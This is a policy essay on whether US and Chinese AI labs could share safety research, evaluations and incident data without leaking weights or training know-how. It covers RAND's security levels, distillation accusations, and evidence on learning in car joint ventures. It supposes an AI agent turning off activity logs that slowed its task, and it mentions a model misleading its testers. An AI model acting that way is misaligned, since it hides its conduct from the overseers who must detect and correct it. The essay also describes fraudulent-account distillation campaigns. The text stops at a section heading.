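# Sharing AI safety work between US and Chinese labs without giving away model weights or know-how

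## What could the two sides share, and what are they trying to protect?

The United States and China are building the world's most advanced artificial intelligence, and each regards the technology as a source of national power. Companies do most of the work. The leaders include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in China. Their systems write software, carry out long tasks with little supervision and find security holes in other people's programs. No one yet knows how to keep such systems safe as they grow more powerful. Researchers in both countries work on that problem, mostly separately. Scientists and officials have often called for them to collaborate more, but each side fears that doing so would strengthen a rival.

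An unsafe model can do harm outside the country that built it. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone may download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI. Chinese officials have the same worry about American models. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as systems that make it easier to find security holes and turn them into weapons, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

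So each government has a selfish reason to want the other's models to be safer. But some of what makes a model safer also makes it more capable. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) offered the rule of thumb that if a technique would make a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Nobody can measure safety in percentages today, so the rule helps only in lopsided cases, not when a technique improves safety and capability about equally. Sheehan also grants that working out how to test for an ability is sometimes close to working out how to build it.

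Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that the United States should keep slowing China's progress, partly by restricting chip sales, but also that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry replied by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

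### What a lab has to lose

A trained model consists of numbers called weights. The developer starts with a network whose weights are more or less random, feeds it enormous amounts of text and other material, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. Further rounds of training shape how the model answers questions and carries out tasks. The result is a very large file of weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion. Anyone who has a model's file and enough computers can run the model.

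Besides the weights, a lab has three assets that went into making them: its training methods, its data and the experience of its staff. The methods are the design of the network, the order of the training stages, and the techniques that keep thousands of chips working efficiently on one job. The data include text and code, as well as problems with checked answers and people's ratings of earlier models' replies. The staff's experience is tacit knowledge, the part of know-how that people learn by doing. For example, an engineer who has watched many training runs fail may recognise early that another one is failing, but may not be able to write down how.

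Someone with a copy of the weights can use the current model, but building the next one takes methods, data and experienced staff. The difference matters because newer models quickly overtake older ones. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. By mid-September it was ninth, ABC News reported. Someone who copied it in July and could not improve it would also have had the ninth-ranked model by then. Weights still give some help with building another model, because their holder can see the original's size and design and use it to generate training material.

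Moonshot published its model's weights together with a technical report and key training infrastructure, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), an article from China's state news agency, Xinhua. The article does not list training data among the released materials. Moonshot says its own computing design and training improvements raised efficiency by 250 percent. A rival can read about such improvements in a report but, without the engineers who made them, may still need months of trial and error to reproduce them.

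Computing power limits how much of that trial and error a lab can do. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A lab that is short of chips gains more from a method that saves computation than a lab with plenty, so the same disclosure can be worth more to a Chinese lab than to an American one. Staff experience has tended to move from China to the US, with many Chinese researchers taking jobs at American labs.

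### Three things they might share

Safety research covers findings and techniques that make models behave as people intend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) therefore cites it as safety work that also improves capability. According to the paper, a better candidate for sharing would be a technique that reliably lowers the risk of a system copying and improving itself without human approval, provided that it reveals nothing of commercial or military value.

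An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, tested whether Kimi K3 could break into computer systems. One test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines and a planned 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

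In that example, a government or lab could separately share or withhold the score, the simulated network, and the techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. Whoever has the simulated network can practise on it. The testers switched off outer safeguards on the closed American models so that refusals would not hide what the models could do, which required more access than outsiders normally get.

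Incident data are records of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its servers, and the agent turns off the activity logs because they slow down its task. A useful record would give the model, the agent's permissions, what the agent did, how the staff noticed and what fixed the problem. Another developer could then check its own agents for the same fault. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index counted 362 AI incidents, according to Caixin Global (2026). Such a count can show a trend, but it won't help an engineer prevent the next incident. The details that would help are also the most likely to expose how a company builds and runs its systems.

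### How closely they might work together

The two countries could improve safety without having their engineers work together. Bucknall and colleagues use "cooperation" to cover both "coordination" and "collaboration". In coordination, parties acknowledge shared views or agree on goals, then pursue them separately. An example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common aims for AI without setting up any joint effort. In collaboration, parties do the work jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a joint testing exercise. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that scholars do not agree on these terms, but the distinction is useful because the two forms reveal different amounts of know-how. A statement of aims reveals almost none, while joint work exposes each side to the other's habits and shortcuts, including things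 that no one thought to list as secret.

Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", is closer to coordination. Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, and the two would exchange some information about emerging threats and ways to detect and limit dangerous abilities. Sheehan expects both sides to benefit, because American researchers have worked longer on the safety of the most advanced models, while Chinese regulators have four years of practice in registering and testing models. The exchange would also help each side judge how well the other understands a given risk, which is easier to tell from conversation than whether the other is acting in good faith.

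Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans. Most American work on AI safety, however, has no foreign co-author. Published papers are also easy to share because they were meant for everyone to read, and the harder decisions concern what companies keep private.

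### The two ecosystems in late 2026

Most of the leading American models are closed. Customers send requests and get answers back, but the company keeps the weights and design details. It can also watch for misuse and cut a customer off. Some models never reach the public. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 as a version of its strongest class of model made safe for general use. It did not release the related Claude Mythos 5 publicly, so independent testers could not evaluate it, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

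The best-known Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for such files, according to figures cited by Xinhua. Alibaba has kept some strong models closed, though, and OpenAI and Google have each released open ones. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. An American lab's arrangement with one Chinese company would therefore not bind the others. If that company used what it learned to build a model and then published it, anyone could benefit.

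Safeguards on the Chinese models are uneven. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June 2026, would help users develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models. It seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models, however. Better safeguards on Chinese models would also protect people in the United States.

Researchers usually measure how far behind Chinese models are by taking the level that a Chinese or open-weight model has reached and finding how long ago an American or closed model first reached it. Estimates for 2026 come mainly from Epoch AI and the two government testers. In November, Dan Wang also gave a figure for the leading labs in *America and China*, a Hoover Institution essay published in Freedom Frequency.

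| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models, May 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | best open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall ability, June 2026 | about 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
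| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Freedom Frequency | leading US and Chinese labs, November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of tests. CAISI included two sets of problems that developers could not have trained on, which may lower the scores of models tuned to public tests. Observers also disagree about the trend. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted in May that CAISI saw the gap widening while Artificial Analysis's index showed it holding steady, and suggested that the American agency probably has a political agenda. UK AISI found that the lag in cyber ability, previously between 6 and 10 months, had narrowed.

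Chinese media often give the gap as a percentage instead, which makes it sound much smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent. That is consistent with a lag of several months. On Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag came to 8 points, or about 5 percent of the top models' scores of just under 160. Epoch AI compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

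The best current estimate is that Chinese models trail American ones by six to nine months, and the gap may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The reason, according to Parekh (2026) in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead*, is that Washington and the American labs had just moved to cut off smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. All these measurements cover only models that outsiders can test, so the real gap is wider if American labs hold back more of their best work than Chinese labs do.

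The size of the gap between American and Chinese labs affects which know-how counts as decisive, meaning know-how that lets a rival catch up in something it could not soon have done alone. If Chinese labs would find a technique on their own within half a year, an American lab that shares it gives up at most half a year of its lead. But the lag is an average over many abilities, and it measures results rather than methods. Some methods could take a rival far longer to work out. Chinese labs also kept the lag short partly by using American chips and the outputs of American models.

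### Why joint ventures are a useful comparison

Companies faced a version of this problem in joint ventures long before AI. A joint venture is a company that two or more firms own together, here usually a foreign firm and a Chinese one. The foreign firm wanted Chinese customers and workers, and in some industries China required it to take a local partner, while the Chinese firm wanted to learn from it. Bucknall and colleagues judge that American firms' ventures gave China's technology industry a significant boost, and they treat semiconductors as a prime example.

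Their main case for AI software is Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that Microsoft set up in 1998. Microsoft owned it outright, so it was not strictly a joint venture, but knowledge flowed through it in more than one direction. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which made very deep networks practical to train and were adopted by developers around the world.

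Joint ventures are the best-measured case of rivals working together while one tries to learn from the other. They ran for decades and left accounts, patents, product ratings and employment records, so economists can compare Chinese firms that had a foreign partner with similar firms that had none. AI labs have no such record. The assets are also fairly similar, since a finished product corresponds to the model weights, and the ability to design the next one corresponds to methods, data and experience.

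Safety cooperation would probably leak less than the joint ventures did, because a venture had to pass on enough for a local factory to make something, while two labs can compare test results without building anything together. But a lab that already has chips and good engineers can try out a rival's method the week it hears of it, whereas a factory takes years to build.

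## How are model weights lost, and how well are they guarded?

A lab can choose what to share with a rival only if the rival cannot steal the rest. RAND, an American policy research organisation, explained how to protect models from theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its researchers interviewed about 30 specialists in AI and security, then proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a lab's defences can probably keep out, and includes all the protections of the levels below it.

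| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough size of one operation | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | one person, several days, up to $1,000 | multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets | one skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | crime syndicates and insiders | ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | software that lets staff use weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
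| SL4 | standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The step from SL4 to SL5 matters most for relations between the United States and China. The most capable states can run more than 100 SL4-level operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-level ones. A leading AI lab could plausibly be one of those few SL5-level targets.

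The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

### Where the labs stand

RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first set of requirements for AI data centres, appeared in May 2026, and the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

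*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report on protecting know-how, says that most leading developers might already have the basic measures. This may be too optimistic, since the speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. A lab that allows this does not meet RAND's benchmark for SL2.

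Labs have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, so any outside estimate is rough. The leading American labs probably meet most of SL2 and some of SL3. None of them should count on keeping out a state that has made stealing their weights a top priority.

Chinese labs have fewer weights to guard. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has no reason to protect its own copy. Moonshot and DeepSeek need to protect their weights mainly before release, while Alibaba also has closed models to protect. A Chinese lab that publishes its weights would therefore mostly risk know-how in an exchange with an American lab.

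### Routes of loss

Outsiders can break into a lab's network through a flaw in its software or with a stolen login. Heavy spending on security does not rule this out. RAND lists Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches. The public record also understates the problem, because most intrusions by the most advanced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them.

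An insider already has access. Someone may bribe or threaten an employee, or an intelligence service may get its own agent hired. RAND's specialists broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk, but SL2 does not protect against them.

A lab's suppliers give attackers a third way in. Labs depend on other companies for chips, cloud computing and software, and much of the software comes from volunteers who publish their code for anyone to use. An attacker who compromises one of these products may be able to get into every lab that uses it.

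Engineers who change jobs take years of experience with them, usually legally, and may not notice which parts of it are general skill and which are their former employer's secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added former employees to RAND's list of threats because former employees pose a much greater risk to know-how than to weights.

A lab has to defend against all of these at once, since even excellent network security won't stop a bribed employee. According to RAND, leading models have already leaked at least once, and perhaps twice, in ways that could not be undone. RAND cites news reports about models from the French company Mistral and from Meta.

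### Why file size protects weights but not ideas

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 2.2 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, or in about nine days at 10 megabits per second. Capping the traffic that leaves the machines holding the weights therefore gives the security team more time to notice the theft and stop it.

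RAND's specialists argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Ten megabits per second is enough for roughly 200,000 words of plain text a second, so a cap need not slow a model's written answers, though it would slow researchers who move large files. Stretching a theft over nine days helps only if someone is watching the network, and a cap on network traffic cannot stop someone from walking out with a disk.

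Now suppose the lab sends a Chinese partner a 10-megabyte safety report, which is 100,000 times smaller than the model and would pass through the slower connection in eight seconds. In one sentence of the report, the lab mentions that the model stopped misleading its testers only after the developers moved one kind of training data from the last stage of training to the first. A rival that had struggled with the same problem would now know which experiment to run first. No traffic limit would catch that sentence, because it is billions of times smaller than the weights.

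Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Specialists at their workshop said that the central idea of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could have leaked in an overheard phone call. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods together halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that average rate, a lab that obtained eight months of a rival's improvements could do the same work with half the chips.

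But a stolen training method is worth less to someone without the chips, data and capable engineers needed to use it. The leading Chinese labs have the engineers. Some ideas also lose their value within weeks, because other labs find them independently or something better replaces them.

### The distillation accusations

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese companies secretly training their models on the answers of American models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese lab that wants Claude's answers in bulk has to use resellers or accounts under false names.

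OpenAI has complained of the practice since early 2025. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' abilities in coordinated campaigns, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer. In a later letter to American lawmakers, Anthropic accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

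By September the company was accusing seven Chinese labs. The totals below come from its February post and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Lab | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
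| Z.ai (Zhipu) | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no new total |
| SenseTime | not accused | no total; bought transcripts from data vendors |

These figures cannot be added together, because they cover different periods and the two sets for Alibaba overlap. They show why the practice is hard to spot. If all the accounts in the letter about Alibaba were active throughout, each averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy ordinary customer. Alibaba's traffic was much more conspicuous at its later peak, with nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or around 850 each.

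In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, also warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). CyberScoop reported that on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the development strategy of six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to the Associated Press (2026).

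China's foreign ministry called the April claims "entirely baseless". In September its commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI, threatened countermeasures and pointed out that companies around the world, including American ones, use distillation. In an earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3, the ministry both denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and defended distillation as common practice, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported the February claims, and Alibaba did not answer a June request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

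In that newspaper, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic does have an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and supports the chip restrictions that it argues distillation undermines. It has also published its conclusions and totals but not the underlying records. However, it says that it traced some accounts to individual researchers and that other companies saw the same groups on their own systems. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* pointed out that China's September reply did not address the allegations against individual companies.

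Several Chinese labs probably trained on Claude's answers on a large scale. There is much less evidence for the agencies' further claim that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI. Counts of exchanges measure traffic, not how much a model improved, and some of the traffic had other uses. For example, Anthropic says that Moonshot gave its own customers Claude's answers and presented them as Kimi's. None of the published figures show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted.

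### What distillation can and cannot copy

Distillation can pass on abilities that show in a model's answers, such as writing code, using software tools and working through a problem in steps. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a distilled model could also gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about either. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. A lab that catches up this way may therefore have a model whose safety training is inadequate for its abilities, so other countries have reason to want that lab to learn better safety methods.

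Distillation does not copy the weights, the training code or the lessons of failed experiments. The company doing it needs chips and a reasonably good model of its own to start from, and it has to distill again whenever the original improves. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This suggests MiniMax had learned to imitate Claude but not to make the same improvements itself.

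Abilities and know-how overlap somewhat, because a strong model can also work as a research assistant. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help with research on model design and to build training exercises, and that Z.ai used it to grade other models' answers and filter training data. A Chinese lab can learn something about building models from such work without any American engineer explaining it.

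Defences against distillation seem to be helping. Z.ai gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, because its staff judged that those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic has seen no attempts on Claude Mythos 5, which it has not released to the public. In October, EconoTimes reported, Anthropic said early results showed that its newest measures cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, labs that relied on distillation will have more reason to seek know-how from people.

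### What a safety exchange would add

All of these routes are already open without any safety cooperation. An exchange would add to the risk through visits, shared computers, large numbers of queries and personal contacts.

Visitors to a lab can see screens and whiteboards and overhear conversations. Meeting at a university or in a third country avoids most of that. Shared computers are dangerous if they connect to the systems that hold the weights, or if someone puts a copy of the weights on them for convenience, since a thief will go for the least protected copy. The two sides can use separate machines that never hold either side's weights. Sharing safety research, evaluations and incident data doesn't require handing over weights, so with these precautions an exchange need not make the weights much easier to steal.

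If a Chinese team tested an American model with 100,000 questions, the test would add little to what a determined lab can already collect, although the distillation campaigns have made large numbers of queries look more worrying. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign got through that many exchanges in about 48 minutes. The test would still carry some risk, because a few well-chosen exchanges can teach a model more than many random ones, and testers would concentrate on the most advanced abilities. Structured access, in which outsiders query a model under set conditions, would let the American lab limit and record the questions.

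A second problem with queries is that if a lab gives safety researchers more generous access, some applicants will not be safety researchers. Anthropic found that its programmes for security researchers, students and start-ups were among the most common ways to set up fraudulent accounts. An exchange between named people at named institutions is easier to police than an open programme.

Personal contacts are the hardest to control. The specialists Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence, the gathering of secrets from and through people, as the most serious threat to know-how. Much of the danger comes from honest employees who say too much in casual conversation or at a conference. A regular exchange would create more such conversations and show each country's intelligence services who works on what. But American and Chinese researchers already meet at conferences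 and write papers together, so the added risk depends on whom a lab sends. A testing specialist who has never worked on training can reveal little about how models are trained.

Anything a lab shares is only as safe as the recipient's security. RAND warns that labs will find it much harder to keep secrets in countries whose intelligence services operate against organisations at home. An American lab should therefore assume that anything it tells a Chinese partner in confidence may reach the Chinese state.

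### Does stronger security help or hinder safety work?

Strong security can make sharing safer. The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose for know-how is compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee only the sensitive information their job requires. A lab that does this knows where its secrets are and who holds them, so it can send people to an exchange who could not reveal its most valuable training methods even by accident. If all employees know the secrets, any conversation with an outsider could leak them, and the lab is likely to forbid such conversations.

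But secrecy rules can also block safety work. To protect know-how against ordinary state operations, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list reviews of what staff publish, strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report relationships. Against a state's top-priority operations, they add a ban on working remotely with the protected know-how, on-site living quarters, and a rule that nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups. They acknowledge that this last rule is especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. For example, a safety researcher studying why a model deceives its users may need to know about its data, each stage of its training and how customers use it. Rules like these would also prevent many of the meetings that an exchange with China depends on.

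Protection clearly has drawbacks, and the specialists mostly disagreed about whether it was worth them. For weights, they also disagreed about who needs access. Some people RAND interviewed wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. If a lab's safety team loses access, it cannot examine the model properly. Software that lets researchers run experiments on the weights but not copy them would ease this conflict between security and safety research.

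A lab can guard its weights more closely than its know-how, for example by keeping the weights at SL4 and most of the know-how at the equivalent of SL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this reasonable when the weights are the likelier target. The lab could then share safety findings under fairly light rules, if someone first removes any training details the reader does not need. Removing them from an account of how an AI agent came to switch off a server's activity logs may take an afternoon. It would have been impossible for reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the training method was itself the finding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that a rival who had obtained that method before publication could have made every later generation of its own models more useful and better behaved.

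## How much did Chinese firms learn from joint ventures?

Before sharing know-how, a lab needs some idea of how much a rival would gain from it. Chinese firms in joint ventures learned from their foreign partners, though carmakers took years to do so. Chinese firms without a foreign partner gained too, and the deals hurt some American companies that had no part in them.

### Customers in exchange for technology

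China built only 2,600 passenger cars in 1978. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) traces China's joint-venture policy for carmakers to a visit that October by a delegation from General Motors (GM). GM's chief executive, Thomas Murphy, suggested a joint venture, an idea that was new to his hosts. China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, liked the idea, and it became national policy. China would give foreign companies access to its customers and workers, and expect them to pass technology to a Chinese partner in return. GM's board vetoed the investment, and the company did not enter China until 1997.

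Chinese partners learned very little from the first car ventures, in the 1980s, which mostly assembled imported kits of parts. China charged tariffs of 180 to 220 percent on finished cars, so a foreign carmaker could make good money by shipping kits for an outdated model instead.

In 1994 the government banned kit assembly, pushed ventures to use local parts, required them to set up research centres, and capped the foreign share at 50 percent. Bai and colleagues think the cap was a compromise. An equal share gave the Chinese partner a strong say over product design and the choice of suppliers, where much of the know-how lay. A lower cap might have discouraged foreign companies from bringing recent models, or from coming at all.

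When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it had to stop making technology transfer an explicit condition of market access. It also dropped the joint-venture requirement for many industries. *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) reports that joint ventures fell from over 60 percent of foreign investment in 1997 to about 20 percent in 2012. Most of the rest came from companies that owned their Chinese operations outright.

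The cap applied to carmakers for much longer. China made an exception for Tesla's Shanghai factory before lifting the cap in 2022. Companies in other industries complained of informal pressure to hand over technology. In a survey that the American Chamber of Commerce in China published in 2018, 21 percent of 434 companies reported such pressure. In aerospace the figure was 44 percent.

### What carmakers learned from their partners

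BMW–Brilliance, a joint venture, makes BMWs for the Chinese market. Its Chinese parent, Brilliance, also makes cars under its own name in its own factories. If Brilliance learned from BMW, those cars should show it.

Bai and colleagues looked for such signs across the industry, using two surveys that the market research firm J.D. Power ran every year from 2001 to 2014, covering models that made up over 90 percent of sales. In one, new owners answered more than 200 questions about faults in the first 90 days, which the researchers grouped under nine headings, such as the engine and the seats. In the other, owners rated over 100 features, grouped under ten headings, such as fuel economy. In 2014 about 110 owners responded for each model.

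Quality rose quickly everywhere. The table gives the number of faults per 100 cars.

| Maker | 2001 to 2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 |
| Chinese carmakers with a foreign partner (own brands) | 485 | 123 |
| Chinese carmakers without a foreign partner | 348 | 133 |

Chinese carmakers with foreign partners started behind the others and finished slightly ahead, but that alone does not prove they learned from their partners. The state owned all the carmakers with partners, while some of the others were private, so the two groups may have improved at different rates even without the ventures. No one can compare the partnered carmakers' own cars from before and after the ventures began, because they launched their own brands only afterwards.

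The researchers avoided this problem by comparing different qualities of the same car. Suppose Brilliance's saloon scores 7 out of 10 for its engine and 5 for everything else, while a typical saloon scores the same for both. Its engine is then a relative strength. If the joint venture's BMW saloon also has a relatively strong engine, Brilliance may have learned from BMW. A government subsidy that raised all of Brilliance's scores by one point would not affect the result, because the engine would still be two points ahead of the rest. The method also controls for trends shared by all cars of a type, such as better engines in every saloon.

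Chinese partners picked up a real but limited part of what their foreign partners did well. When a joint venture's car scored one standard deviation higher on some quality, the Chinese partner's own car of the same type scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on that quality, compared with cars from other Chinese makers. This link is about 17 percent as strong as the one between two cars of the same type from a single joint venture, or 28 percent for ventures that began before 2000.

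Other explanations for the resemblance fit the evidence less well. Companies probably didn't pick partners with similar strengths, since the early Chinese partners had hardly any experience with passenger cars, and politics and chance decided many matches. In 1978, for example, a Chinese minister went to Germany hoping for a deal with Daimler-Benz, noticed that Volkswagens were the most popular cars on the street, and paid Volkswagen a surprise visit instead. Household surveys showed no sign that the partners were designing cars for the same buyers. Brand image doesn't explain the pattern either, because better-known partnerships did not produce more similar cars. In consumer surveys, 74 percent of people knew that BMW and Brilliance were partners, while only 7 percent knew that Peugeot's parent company and Changan were.

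To estimate how much this learning improved overall quality, Bai and colleagues compared the Chinese partners' 498 faults per 100 cars in 2001 with the joint ventures' average of 179 over the whole period. Multiplying the difference of 319 by 0.098 gives about 31 faults avoided, or 8.3 percent of the total improvement of 375. The calculation assumes that general quality passes between partners at the same rate as particular strengths, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

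The 2022 revision of an earlier draft, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2020), gives different numbers. It reports an effect of 0.087 standard deviations and an improvement of 3.8 to 12.7 percent in the quality of the partners' cars between 2007 and 2014. The abstract of the version Bai and colleagues published in 2025 gives 8.3 percent for the improvement.

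In a summary for Harvard, Duarte called these gains relatively modest and a reason to doubt that such policies are essential to a country's competitiveness. That is a fair conclusion about the ownership rule, but the 8.3 percent covers only what the partners learned beyond what every Chinese carmaker could learn from foreign companies' presence in the country. The total contribution of foreign carmakers could be much larger.

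### How the know-how moved

Very little of what Chinese firms learned from joint ventures came through formal sales of technology. Chinese records for 2001 to 2019 list 10,626 patent transfers and licences involving the car industry, and only 27 came from a joint venture. The records leave out deals in which a foreign parent sold technology directly to its own venture, but those deals would not explain what the Chinese partner learned from the venture.

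More of the knowledge moved with workers who changed jobs. Bai and colleagues used the LinkedIn profiles of 52,898 people who had worked in the car industry to follow moves between companies. Of those who left a joint venture for a Chinese carmaker, 27.2 percent went to the venture's own Chinese parent, compared with the 9.3 percent expected if they had moved at random. The extra moves account for about 34 percent of what the Chinese parents learned.

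Shared suppliers account for another 14 percent. A joint venture's car and its Chinese partner's car had 12 known suppliers in common on average, while unrelated pairs had 5.4. A supplier that learns to meet a foreign company's standards can sell better parts to a Chinese company too.

In the 2022 draft, workers accounted for up to 54 percent of the learning and suppliers for up to 65 percent. Those shares add up to more than 100 percent, so they must overlap. The newer figures come from a calculation that includes both together, and they leave about half of the learning unexplained. Even the newer shares are rough, because LinkedIn covers only some workers and companies that work closely together may exchange both staff and ideas for some other reason.

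Tacit knowledge seems to have mattered more than visible features. Bai and colleagues tracked nine new technologies and found no sign that partners tended to adopt the same ones. Most, such as hill-start assistance, were available to any carmaker from outside suppliers. They found a hint of learning for three technologies that demand more engineering skill, including turbocharged engines, but it could have been chance.

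The learning was also slow. It appeared only in ventures that began before 2000, and most clearly after more than ten years of partnership. Chinese partners learned more as the joint venture built more cars, but not as they built more of their own, which suggests that they learned by watching the venture at work.

This fits the worry that personal contacts are the hardest part of an AI safety exchange to control. Lending engineers to a joint project for years would be much more like the carmakers' joint ventures than sending a written report would.

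### What other Chinese firms gained

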